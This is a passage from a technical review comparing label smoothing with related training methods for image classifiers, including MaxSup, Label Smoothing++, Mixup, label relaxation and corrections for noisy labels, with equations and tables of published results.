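| Regularization part only | up 0.722 | down 0.665 | down 0.057 |
| MaxSup | up 0.789 | down 0.732 | down 0.057 |

All four losses correct the mistake. Smoothing does so more weakly than hard targets, and MaxSup does so more strongly.

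Hard targets close the gap between the top wrong logit and the labelled logit with a strength of $1 + p_{\max} - p_y$, where $p_{\max}$ and $p_y$ are the probabilities of the top wrong class and the labelled class. Smoothing subtracts $\alpha$ from this strength and MaxSup adds $\alpha$. In the example, the strengths are 1.42 for hard targets, 1.32 for smoothing and 1.52 for MaxSup. When the network is wrong, $p_{\max}$ is larger than $p_y$, so the strength under hard targets is above 1. Smoothing at $\alpha = 0.1$ therefore weakens the correction by less than 10 percent and never reverses it. "Error amplification" is accurate for the smoothing term alone but overstates the effect of the whole loss.

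MaxSup also has the same best solution as label smoothing. For an example with one certain label, the labelled logit is the largest at the minimum of the smoothed loss, so the two losses are equal there and nearby. The MaxSup loss is convex in the logits, so it has no lower point elsewhere. A network that fits all its training images perfectly would therefore give the wrong classes equal logits under either loss, and any difference between the trained networks must come from images misclassified during training.

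Label smoothing and MaxSup have different best predictions when labels are uncertain. If an input's most likely class has probability $c$, smoothing lowers the best confidence by $\alpha(c-1/K)$, while MaxSup lowers it by $\alpha(1-1/K)$ regardless of $c$. For the blurry photographs that show a wolf 70 percent of the time, the best confidence in the wolf is 0.64 under smoothing and 0.61 under MaxSup. If the probabilities of the top two classes are less than $\alpha$ apart, the MaxSup loss is instead lowest when the network gives both classes the same confidence. At 52 and 48 percent, both get 0.46, so the prediction doesn't show which class is more likely.

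### Accuracy and the size of the correction

Zhou and colleagues trained DeiT-Small, a small vision transformer, on ImageNet. Its accuracy was 74.39 percent with hard targets, 76.08 percent with label smoothing and 76.49 percent with MaxSup.

They also tested their explanation by removing error amplification from the smoothing term and training with the regularization part alone, which raised accuracy by only 0.07 points. This gain is too small to show that error amplification does real harm, but the gradients explain why one should not expect a larger one. Suppose an ImageNet network ranks the labelled class second out of 1,000. Of the smoothing term's downward push on the labelled logit, about 0.0998 comes from the regularization part, which covers 998 classes, and 0.0001 comes from error amplification, which covers one, so removing error amplification barely changes the push.

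MaxSup changes much more. When the network is wrong, it replaces smoothing's push of 0.1 against the labelled logit with a push of about the same size against the top wrong logit. If MaxSup's advantage over smoothing is real, it probably comes from this change. The main problem with smoothing would then be that it penalizes the labelled logit at all while the network is still wrong. Most of that penalty is in the part that Zhou and colleagues call regularization.

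An older experiment tested the same loss under another name. With a margin of zero, the penalty in margin-based smoothing becomes $\lambda\sum_k(z_{\max}-z_k)$, which equals $\lambda K(z_{\max}-\bar z)$. That is MaxSup apart from the scale. (The networks must have used an average over classes where the formula has a sum. With 200 classes, a sum would make $\lambda = 0.05$ equivalent to $\alpha = 10$, and at any $\alpha$ of 1 or more the loss is lowest when all the logits are equal.) Liu and colleagues compared it with label smoothing on Tiny-ImageNet with a ResNet-50, using equal weights:

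| Weight (α or λ) | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, label smoothing | 65.78 | 65.02 | 65.39 | 65.60 |
| Accuracy, zero margin | 65.15 | 65.43 | 65.14 | 66.02 |
| ECE, label smoothing | 3.17 | 6.53 | 12.05 | 18.04 |
| ECE, zero margin | 2.50 | 7.70 | 14.48 | 21.93 |

Each loss was more accurate at two of the four weights, and both averaged 65.4 percent. On the bird photographs, the zero-margin loss was 73.9 percent accurate and smoothing was 74.5 percent accurate. Liu and colleagues took the similar scores as evidence that the two losses are nearly equivalent.

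At weights of 0.1 and above, networks trained with the zero-margin loss were worse calibrated than those trained with smoothing, and the difference grew with the weight. This fits the calculation for uncertain labels, in which MaxSup lowers confidence on ambiguous inputs more than smoothing does. An engineer who replaces smoothing with MaxSup may need a smaller $\alpha$ to get usable raw probabilities.

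These results don't rule out a gain on ImageNet. The two losses differ on misclassified examples, and a network that fits most of a small training set has few of these, while an ImageNet network still misclassifies many of its augmented training images. But the results do show that the gain isn't general, and 0.41 points on one transformer is a small margin.

*Mitigating Error Amplification in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) offers some indirect support for treating misclassified examples differently. Adversarial training teaches a network to resist small image changes designed to mislead it, and the fast version makes those changes with less computation. The researchers sorted the training images into groups by confidence and changed the softening of the labels for one group at a time. Changing it only for the least confident group, most of which the network misclassified, raised accuracy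 on unaltered images by 1.18 points on average and accuracy under one standard attack by 1.40. Applying the same change to images of middling confidence destabilized training, perhaps because that group's membership kept changing. The setting is far from ordinary image classification, and the experiment did not use MaxSup.

### Features and transfer

Zhou and colleagues' other main claim is that MaxSup avoids the compression that smoothing causes. In their ImageNet networks, MaxSup preserved more of the distance between images of the same class than smoothing did, while keeping the classes well separated. Their heat maps of the image regions that influenced the networks' answers also show MaxSup networks responding more to the distinguishing parts of an object. The maps illustrate the claim for the images shown, but the measurements are better evidence.

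On CIFAR-10, linear probes on frozen features reached 81.4 percent accuracy with hard targets, 74.6 percent with label smoothing and 81.0 percent with MaxSup. MaxSup thus recovered 6.4 of the 6.8 points lost with label smoothing.

The logit penalty's results do not fit the explanation that within-class distance decides how well features transfer. On validation images, the penalty preserved more within-class distance than MaxSup, yet its features transferred worst. Class separation, which also takes the distance between classes into account, does predict this poor transfer, since Kornblith and colleagues found much higher class separation with the logit penalty than with smoothing.

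Estimates of the harm from smoothing also differ. In the 2021 transfer study by Kornblith and colleagues, smoothing lowered probe accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 0.8 points, and even the logit penalty lowered it by only 2.2. Zhou and colleagues, who also used features pretrained on ImageNet, found that smoothing lowered accuracy on the same dataset by 6.8 points. Their hard-target baseline was 11 points lower than the 2021 baseline, so the two probes must have differed in some important way, such as input image size or tuning. The estimate by Kornblith and colleagues is more reliable because they chose the probe's regularization on held-out data and averaged eight pretraining runs. A less carefully tuned probe may exaggerate the harm from compact features, and therefore the benefit of MaxSup.

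The recovery is also surprisingly large, given that MaxSup treats every correctly classified image exactly as smoothing does. If it holds up, most of the damage that smoothing does to transfer must come from images the network gets wrong during training. Measuring whether MaxSup's advantage shrinks as a network fits more of its training set could test this.

The claim that MaxSup preserves the features still rests only on experiments by the group that proposed it. The zero-margin experiments measured accuracy and calibration but not transfer, and the June 2026 comparison by Bahavan and colleagues covers fifteen ways of training a network, including hard targets, but not MaxSup. The 2021 results count against the claim that MaxSup improves accuracy.

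## Other ways of softening the labels

Label smoothing gives every wrong class the same share of the target, although a BMW looks much more like a garbage truck than a carrot. Researchers have replaced these equal shares with class similarities learned during training, the label of a second image, or a set of acceptable targets. Others keep the shares equal but vary their size from one example to the next.

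### Learned class similarities

*Delving Deep Into Label Smoothing* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2021) introduced online label smoothing, which takes the soft part of the target from the network's own predictions. In every epoch, it averages the predictions over the training images of each class and mixes the average with the hard target. For example, if the average prediction for images of cars is 85 percent car, 10 percent truck, 3 percent cat and 2 percent frog, an equal mix with the hard target gives 0.925 for car, 0.05 for truck, 0.015 for cat and 0.01 for frog.

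The average includes the labelled class, so once the network gives that class nearly all its probability on the training images, the average is nearly a hard target and little softening remains. Chhabra and colleagues saw this on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes. They also point out that recomputing the averages over the whole training set in every epoch takes a lot of computation.

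Zipf label smoothing ranks the wrong classes by the network's current scores and gives each a share of probability that depends only on its rank. The shares shrink as word frequencies do under Zipf's law, where the second most common word appears about half as often as the first. If three wrong classes split 0.1 of probability, their shares are about 0.055, 0.027 and 0.018. In a table by Chhabra and colleagues, the method's accuracy on Tiny-ImageNet is 5 points below that of hard targets, but the table gathers results from papers with different training setups, so it isn't a reliable way to rank the methods.

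Label Smoothing++, Chhabra and colleagues' own method, fixes the value for the labelled class and lets the network learn the rest:

$$\text{target}_k = \begin{cases}1-\alpha & k=y\\ \alpha\,C_{yk} & k\neq y\end{cases}\qquad \sum_{k\neq y}C_{yk}=1$$

Here $C$ is a table with one row for each class, and row $y$ divides the spare probability among the wrong classes. Every row starts uniform. If the row for "car" ends at 0.8 for truck and 0.1 each for cat and frog, the target at $\alpha = 0.1$ is 0.9 for car, 0.08 for truck, and 0.01 each for cat and frog. The truck logit should then be 2.4 below the car logit, and the other two 4.5 below it.

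For given predictions, the ordinary loss, $-\sum_k \text{target}_k\log p_k$, is lowest when all the spare probability goes to the single most likely wrong class. When Chhabra and colleagues trained the table with this loss, it became concentrated on a few entries, and accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 80.5 percent, slightly below the 80.7 percent of ordinary smoothing. To avoid this, they use the ordinary loss to update the network but swap the two distributions, $-\sum_k p_k\log\text{target}_k$, to update the table. The swapped loss is lowest when each entry equals that class's average share of the probability the network gives to wrong classes.

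The table thus copies the network's predictions while the network learns to predict the table's values. If the two matched exactly, neither would change, whatever similarities between classes they contained. The similarities must therefore come from earlier in training, when the network still confuses cars with trucks. The learned tables look sensible. On CIFAR-10, the row for "dog" favors "cat", and on Animals-10N, which consists of five pairs of easily confused animals, each animal's row favors its look-alike.

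Chhabra and colleagues compared four kinds of target in the same training setup, with $\alpha = 0.1$ for Label Smoothing++ throughout. The figures are accuracies in percent:

| Dataset and network | Hard targets | Label smoothing | Online smoothing | Label Smoothing++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, LeNet | 82.23 | 82.55 | 82.97 | 83.79 |
| House numbers, LeNet | 89.40 | 89.35 | 89.19 | 89.77 |
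| CIFAR-10, AlexNet | 79.98 | 80.66 | 80.71 | 81.19 |
| Facial expressions, ResNet-18 | 70.10 | 70.61 | 70.67 | 70.80 |
| Animals-10N, ResNet-18 | 85.00 | 86.13 | 86.35 | 86.51 |
| 100 ImageNet classes, ResNet-18 | 81.72 | 82.22 | 82.56 | 82.70 |
| 100 ImageNet classes, ResNet-50 | 83.96 | 84.58 | 84.71 | 85.06 |

On average, label smoothing scored 0.53 points higher than hard targets, and Label Smoothing++ scored another 0.53 points higher. Online smoothing scored only 0.15 points above label smoothing. Several of the differences are within the spread between runs, but Label Smoothing++ came first in every row. With a pretrained video network on HMDB51, a set of human action clips, accuracy was 45.9 percent with hard targets, 49.7 with label smoothing and 51.3 with Label Smoothing++. On three text datasets, Label Smoothing++ beat label smoothing by 0.4 points or less.

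On the Fashion-MNIST training images, label smoothing made the class clusters compact and placed their centers at nearly equal distances from each other. Label Smoothing++, which learns its targets, also made the clusters compact, but the distances between their centers resembled those under hard targets. The method retains similarity only between whole classes. Every photograph of a car has the same target, whether or not the car looks like a truck.

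Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Class Unique Features in Fine-Grained Visual Classification*, tried to remove the similarities between classes completely instead of keeping them. They found a feature that responded strongly to a red-winged blackbird and also responded to two other species of blackbird, and they wanted features that respond to only one species. Their target gives a fixed probability to the labelled class and the rest to the wrong class to which the network currently gives the lowest probability. Training keeps raising the lowest wrong probability, so it settles only when the wrong probabilities are all equal. They report accuracy well above ordinary training, with state-of-the-art results for 2020 on aircraft and car models. This fits Shen and colleagues' finding that smoothing pushes similar poodle breeds further apart.

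### Blending the images too

Mixup, one of the blending methods in the 2026 recipes, averages the pixels and the labels of two training images, $x_i$ and $x_j$, with the same weight:

$$\hat x = \lambda x_i + (1-\lambda)x_j,\qquad \hat y = \lambda y_i + (1-\lambda)y_j$$

The weight $\lambda$ is random. *SmoothOperator* (Bahavan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) draws it from Beta(2,2), a distribution that favors values near one half, so the larger of the two shares averages 69 percent. Other recipes use distributions that favor values near 0 or 1, so most blends look almost like a single image.

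Mixup differs from label smoothing because the network can detect the fainter image. If it could not, the two methods would amount to the same thing. The second image can come from any class, so the remaining 31 percent of the label would be spread over all classes on average, as with $\alpha = 0.31$. Because the network can detect both images, the loss is lowest when the predicted probabilities match their proportions in the blend. For a blend of 70 percent car and 30 percent frog, the best logit gap between the two classes is only 0.85. The softness of the target therefore reflects what is in the input, unlike that of a smoothed label. Mixup ignores which classes look alike, and pairs a car with a frog as readily as with a truck.

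Horowitz and Gal note that earlier research found that Mixup improves calibration. Training on labels that average 69 percent should lower confidence in general, so Mixup, like smoothing, probably risks making an already calibrated network underconfident.

*SmoothOperator* directly tests Mixup's effect on features by comparing networks trained with and without it. Both versions use label smoothing and an objective called SpHOR, which pulls the features of each image toward a vector for its class. Bahavan and colleagues froze the trained networks and fitted a linear classifier to the features. Mixup raised the classifier's accuracy from 74.2 to 77.1 percent on birds, from 83.5 to 85.8 on aircraft and from 91.8 to 92.9 on cars. The classifiers predicted the same classes that the networks had trained on, so the gains don't show that Mixup helps features transfer to new classes.

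### Sets of acceptable targets

Label smoothing still uses one exact distribution as the target, even though nobody knows whether the right probability for a given photograph is 91 or 95 percent. *From Label Smoothing to Label Relaxation* (Lienen and Hüllermeier, 2021) objects that smoothing therefore penalizes some predictions for giving the correct class more probability than the target does. The paper instead proposes a set of targets containing every distribution in which the wrong classes together have a probability of at most $\alpha$. A prediction inside the set has zero loss. For this reason, *Unification and Optimization of Robust Supervised Learning* (2026) puts the method in a separate category from those that soften a single target.

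For a prediction outside the set, the loss is its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the closest member. That member gives the labelled class $1-\alpha$ and divides $\alpha$ among the wrong classes in the same proportions as the network does. The proportions then cancel, which leaves a loss that depends only on the probability of the labelled class:

$$L = (1-\alpha)\log\frac{1-\alpha}{p_y}+\alpha\log\frac{\alpha}{1-p_y}\qquad\text{if } p_y<1-\alpha,\text{ otherwise } 0$$

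The table compares the losses for four predictions about a photograph of a car, with ten classes and $\alpha = 0.1$. The smoothing column shows how far the label smoothing loss is above its minimum of 0.500.

| Prediction | Hard target | Label smoothing | Label relaxation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car 0.91, the rest equal | 0.094 | 0 | 0 |
| Car 0.91, truck 0.05, the rest equal | 0.094 | 0.039 | 0 |
| Car 0.99, the rest equal | 0.010 | 0.121 | 0 |
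| Car 0.70, truck 0.22, the rest equal | 0.357 | 0.208 | 0.116 |

Outside the set, gradient descent lowers each wrong logit in proportion to that class's probability, as it does under hard targets, so the truck's lead over the frog shrinks. Once the car's probability reaches 0.9, the gradients become zero and any remaining lead stays.

Lienen and Hüllermeier tested relaxation on handwritten digits, clothes, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They tuned the strength of each method on held-out training data, once for accuracy and once for expected calibration error (ECE). The figures for CIFAR-100, tuned for ECE and averaged over five runs, are accuracy followed by ECE, in percent:

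| Network | Hard targets, temperature scaling | Label smoothing | Focal loss | Label relaxation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 68.9 / 5.3 | 71.1 / 8.5 | 68.4 / 4.8 | 70.3 / 4.6 |
| ResNet-56 | 70.9 / 4.1 | 73.0 / 5.3 | 73.8 / 2.4 | 72.9 / 1.7 |
| DenseNet | 68.7 / 9.6 | 70.4 / 7.7 | 68.1 / 13.3 | 70.3 / 8.5 |

Over the six combinations of network and CIFAR dataset, relaxation had a lower ECE than smoothing in five and slightly lower accuracy in all six. Relaxation's average rank over all the experiments, from 1 (best) to 5, was 1.56 for ECE and 2.56 for accuracy, compared with 3.38 and 2.00 for smoothing. On these results, relaxation is the better choice when the raw probabilities matter, and smoothing is better when only accuracy does.

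Relaxation also beat temperature scaling in four of the six settings, but this result is less convincing. The networks used for temperature scaling trained on 15 percent less data, and the researchers picked the temperature from a short list of values. Their calibration errors after scaling, 4 to 10 percent on CIFAR-100, are mostly higher than those in other studies. Wang and colleagues, for example, got 1.35 percent.

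The idea also works with labels that are already soft. *Epistemic Learning from Imprecise Annotation* (2026) uses the set of distributions that give the best-supported class at least the probability it has in the soft label. If six of ten people call a picture a cat, three a dog and one a fox, the set contains every distribution with at least 0.6 on cat. The method trains two output layers on opposite extremes of this set. One target puts the remaining 0.4 on the layer's least likely class, as in Zheng and colleagues' loss, and the other puts it on the layer's most likely class. The method leaves hard labels unchanged because the lower bound is already 1, whereas Lienen and Hüllermeier relax hard labels by a chosen amount.

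### Amounts that vary by example

*SmoothOperator* keeps the uniform distribution but gives each training image its own smoothing coefficient. Bahavan and colleagues developed it for open-set recognition, in which a network must classify images from the classes it was trained on and reject images from any other class. For example, a classifier trained on five skin diseases should reject an image of a sixth. Compact, well-separated classes help with this, as they do with detecting other unfamiliar inputs.

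The method plugs into objectives that scale the features $h$ to length 1, so that they lie on a sphere. Some of these compare an image with other images, and some compare it with a vector $\mu_k$ of length 1 for each class $k$. For the second kind, the part of the loss that depends on the target splits in two:

$$L = \underbrace{\frac{1}{2\tau}\sum_k \text{target}_k\,\|h-\mu_k\|^2}_{\text{alignment}}+\underbrace{\log\sum_k \exp\!\Big(\!-\frac{\|h-\mu_k\|^2}{2\tau}\Big)}_{\text{uniformity}}$$

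This is the usual cross-entropy in another form, with $\tau$ as a fixed temperature. Alignment pulls the features toward each class vector in proportion to its weight in the target. Uniformity pushes the features away from all the class vectors, which spreads the images over the sphere. The label appears only in the alignment part, so smoothing can change only the pull. It moves a share $\alpha(1-1/K)$ of the pull from the image's own class to the others. With 100 classes and $\alpha = 0.2$, the pull toward the right class falls from 1 to 0.802.

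Bahavan and colleagues argue that images already well inside their class can do with less pull, while images close to another class need more. To tell them apart, they train a linear classifier alongside the network without letting it influence the features. For image $i$, let $m_i$ be the probability this classifier gives the right class minus the highest probability it gives any other. The smoothing coefficient is then

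$$\alpha_i = \frac{2\alpha}{1+e^{-s\,m_i}}$$

where $s$ sets how strongly the amount varies. With $\alpha = 0.2$ and $s = 3$, an image with a margin of 0.9 gets a coefficient of 0.37, one with no margin gets 0.2, and one that the classifier gets wrong by 0.5 gets 0.07. Like MaxSup, the method thus removes most of the smoothing from images that the network misclassifies.

They evaluated it with the open-set classification rate (OSCR), the share of known images that the network accepts and classifies correctly, averaged over thresholds that let in more or fewer unknown images. The table shows OSCR in percent for one of the four objectives, supervised contrastive learning, which trains the network to give images of the same class similar features. The hard unknown classes resemble the known ones more closely.

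| Unknown images | No smoothing | Same amount for every image | Amount varies by image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, easy | 59.5 | 61.4 | 62.5 |
| Birds, hard | 54.5 | 56.6 | 57.2 |
| Aircraft, easy | 69.2 | 70.9 | 72.1 |
| Aircraft, hard | 68.5 | 66.9 | 69.3 |
| Cars, easy | 82.1 | 83.6 | 83.7 |
| Cars, hard | 75.6 | 75.4 | 75.6 |

Fixed smoothing raised the score in four rows and lowered it in two, and varying the amount of smoothing did at least slightly better than fixed smoothing in all six. The largest gain in the study came from the same objective with a different confidence score, where OSCR on the hard aircraft rose from 64.5 to 67.5, a relative gain of 4.7 percent. Across four objectives, four confidence scores and six sets of unknown images, the method raised OSCR in 87 of 96 comparisons and lowered it in the other 9. Only eight gains exceeded 2 percent.

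The comparison probably favors the method a little, because Bahavan and colleagues chose $s$ separately for each dataset and objective but took the fixed amounts, 0.3 for birds and 0.2 for aircraft and cars, from earlier work without tuning them. Mixup also mattered much more than the distribution of the smoothing. Adding it to SpHOR raised OSCR on the easy aircraft from 69.1 to 77.4, and varying the smoothing then raised it to 77.6.

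### Agreement between similar images

Horowitz and Gal's neighborhood smoothing keeps the hard labels and softens the predictions instead. After a warm-up, it finds the ten training images with the features most similar to each image's. It then penalizes disagreement between the image's prediction and those of its neighbors, measured with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each of two distributions with their midpoint. Like the confidence penalties, it acts on the predictions, but it pulls them toward those of similar images rather than toward the uniform distribution. If photographs of wolves and huskies have similar features, the network can keep a prediction of 70 percent wolf and 30 percent husky.

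Averaging two neighbors' confidences helps only if their errors differ. Suppose two answers have 80 and 90 percent chances of being right, and the network gives them confidences of 90 and 80. The average, 85, halves both errors. If the network instead gives them 90 and 100, it is overconfident by 10 points on both. The average, 95, is then off by 15 and 5 points, and the total squared error rises. Averaging therefore can't remove overconfidence that all the images share, but a single temperature can correct it.

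The results match this division of labor. After temperature scaling, the negative log-likelihood of a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100 was 0.849 with hard targets, 0.895 with label smoothing and 0.794 with neighborhood smoothing. On CIFAR-10 the figures were 0.186, 0.219 and 0.170. In all five image settings, neighborhood smoothing also ranked right answers above wrong ones better than hard targets did, whereas label smoothing usually does worse than hard targets. But on online discussion posts, neighborhood smoothing barely improved on hard targets (0.729 against 0.731), and label smoothing was far better (0.636). Horowitz and Gal suggest that the method needs features that can adapt, and the text network used frozen word embeddings.

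### Wrong labels

Real datasets contain mistakes, and a large network can memorize them. Szegedy and colleagues describe label smoothing as a form of label noise. By that description, if random classes replace a share $a$ of the labels, the errors act as smoothing with a coefficient of $a$. Adding smoothing of 0.1 to data with $a = 0.2$ gives a total coefficient of 0.28.

On this reasoning, the way to correct for random errors is to do the opposite of smoothing. Lukasik, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2020), in *Does label smoothing mitigate label noise?*, show that an established method called backward correction does this. Its target, $(y - a u)/(1-a)$, where $u$ is the uniform distribution, is label smoothing with a coefficient of $-a/(1-a)$. With ten classes and $a = 0.2$, the labelled class gets 1.225 and each other class gets −0.025. Averaged over the random errors, the targets are 1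 for the true class and 0 for the rest. Forward correction, a related method, leaves the label unchanged and mixes the same amount of noise into the network's predictions before computing the loss.

Lukasik and colleagues then tested whether smoothing makes things worse. They replaced 20 percent of the training labels with random ones and measured accuracy on correctly labelled test images, in percent, with every coefficient at 0.1:

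| Dataset and network | Hard targets | Label smoothing | Forward correction | Backward correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-32 | 57.1 | 60.7 | 61.3 | 53.9 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-56 | 54.9 | 59.0 | 60.0 | 52.3 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-32 | 80.4 | 84.0 | 80.8 | 77.2 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-56 | 78.0 | 81.0 | 79.7 | 77.3 |

Smoothing gained 3 to 4 points, several times its usual gain on clean labels. Raising the coefficients well above the actual noise rate helped all three methods on the CIFAR datasets, and backward correction then beat hard targets too. On ImageNet, the best smoothing reached 71.6 percent, compared with 70.9 for hard targets and 73.4 for forward correction.

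The gain came largely from memorizing fewer mistakes. On the mislabelled CIFAR-100 training images, the ResNet-32 with hard targets predicted the wrong label it was trained on 17.9 percent of the time and the true class 39.9 percent. With $\alpha = 0.2$, the figures were 8.3 and 53.0 percent. Lukasik and colleagues attribute this to smoothing's effect as a regularizer. In a linear model with squared error and centered inputs, smoothing multiplies the weights by $1-\alpha$. They also found that flipping 5 percent of one class's labels in an artificial problem moved the boundary toward that class, and that smoothing moved it back. They leave open how this fits with the theory, in which smoothing acts in the wrong direction.

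Wei, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *To Smooth or Not?*, worked out when a negative coefficient is better. Suppose that a two-class problem with clean labels does best with a coefficient $r^*$, and that each label flips with probability $e$. The best coefficient for the noisy labels is then

$$r = \frac{r^*-2e}{1-2e}$$

If $r^*$ is 0.2, the best smoothing coefficient is 0.11 when 5 percent of the labels are wrong, zero at 10 percent and −0.33 at 20 percent. The errors provide some of the smoothing the network needs, and when they provide too much, training has to subtract the excess. On small tabular datasets, Wei and colleagues found that positive coefficients did best at low noise rates and negative ones at high rates. When the two classes have different error rates, no single coefficient removes the bias, and the network becomes overconfident about the class with fewer errors.

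The formula holds on average over many noisy labels, but a large network sees only one label for each image and can fit it. At 20 percent noise, the best target in the example is 1.17 for the labelled class and −0.17 for the other, which average to the intended 0.9 and 0.1 over many draws. With a single draw, the loss has no minimum, which probably explains why Wang and colleagues and Xia and colleagues had failed and unstable runs with negative smoothing. Wei and colleagues train with the ordinary loss first and then switch to negative smoothing, and they found that this improved performance significantly. Networks learn clean and easy examples first, so after the switch the negative coefficient mostly strengthens correct patterns.

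In Lukasik and colleagues' experiments, smoothing helped at a noise rate where the theory would usually recommend a negative coefficient, so regularization can outweigh the bias at moderate noise. *An Investigation of how Label Smoothing Affects Generalization* (2020) also derives an optimal positive amount for noisy labels, but leaves open whether theory can justify smoothing when every label is correct. *A Gift from Label Smoothing* (2022) uses an auxiliary classifier to adapt the amount. In *Mitigating Label Noise through Data Ambiguation* (2023), the target is again a set. If another class seems plausible for an image, the set includes that class, the given label and every mixture of the two, which makes it more likely to contain the truth. In Horowitz and Gal's four tests under label noise, neighborhood smoothing lowered ECE every time but improved the likelihood only once.

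Label errors also weaken the case against smoothed teachers. A teacher that has memorized wrong labels passes them on to its student, and smoothing reduces this memorization. With 20 percent label noise on CIFAR-100, a smoothed teacher ($\alpha = 0.1$, temperature 2) raised the student's accuracy from 64.0 to 64.5 percent for the ResNet-32 and from 64.3 to 65.6 percent for the ResNet-56. With a teacher trained using forward correction, student accuracy was higher still, at 66.7 and 66.4 percent respectively.

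On CIFAR-10 the reported gains are much larger, from 80.4 to 87.0 percent and from 78.0 to 87.1. But the figures for students of unsmoothed teachers match those for networks trained with no teacher to two decimals. They may be the same runs, in which case most of the gain could come from distillation itself. The CIFAR-100 results are more reliable and show a modest benefit.

The methods differ in what the target contains, what it retains about similarity and what it costs:

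| Method | Target | Information kept | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label smoothing | Equal share for every class | None about which wrong classes are similar | Almost none |
| Online smoothing | Hard label mixed with the class's average prediction | Class similarity, until the network is nearly certain | Averages over the training set in every epoch |
| Zipf smoothing | Shares that shrink with a wrong class's rank | Order of the wrong classes | Sorting the scores |
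| Label Smoothing++ | Fixed value for the label, learned division of the rest | Similarity between whole classes | A table of $K(K-1)$ numbers |
| Mixup | Labels of two images, in proportion | How much of each image is present | Blending the images |
| Label relaxation | Anything with at most α on the wrong classes | Similarity left when the label reaches $1-\alpha$ | Almost none |
| *SmoothOperator* | Equal share, larger for well-separated images | None about which wrong classes are similar | A linear classifier and one more setting to tune |
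| Neighborhood smoothing | Hard label, plus agreement with similar images | Patterns that neighboring images share | Under 1% more training time on CIFAR |
| Negative smoothing | More than 1 for the label, less than 0 for the rest | Depends on the data | A suitable coefficient for the noise, and a warm-up |
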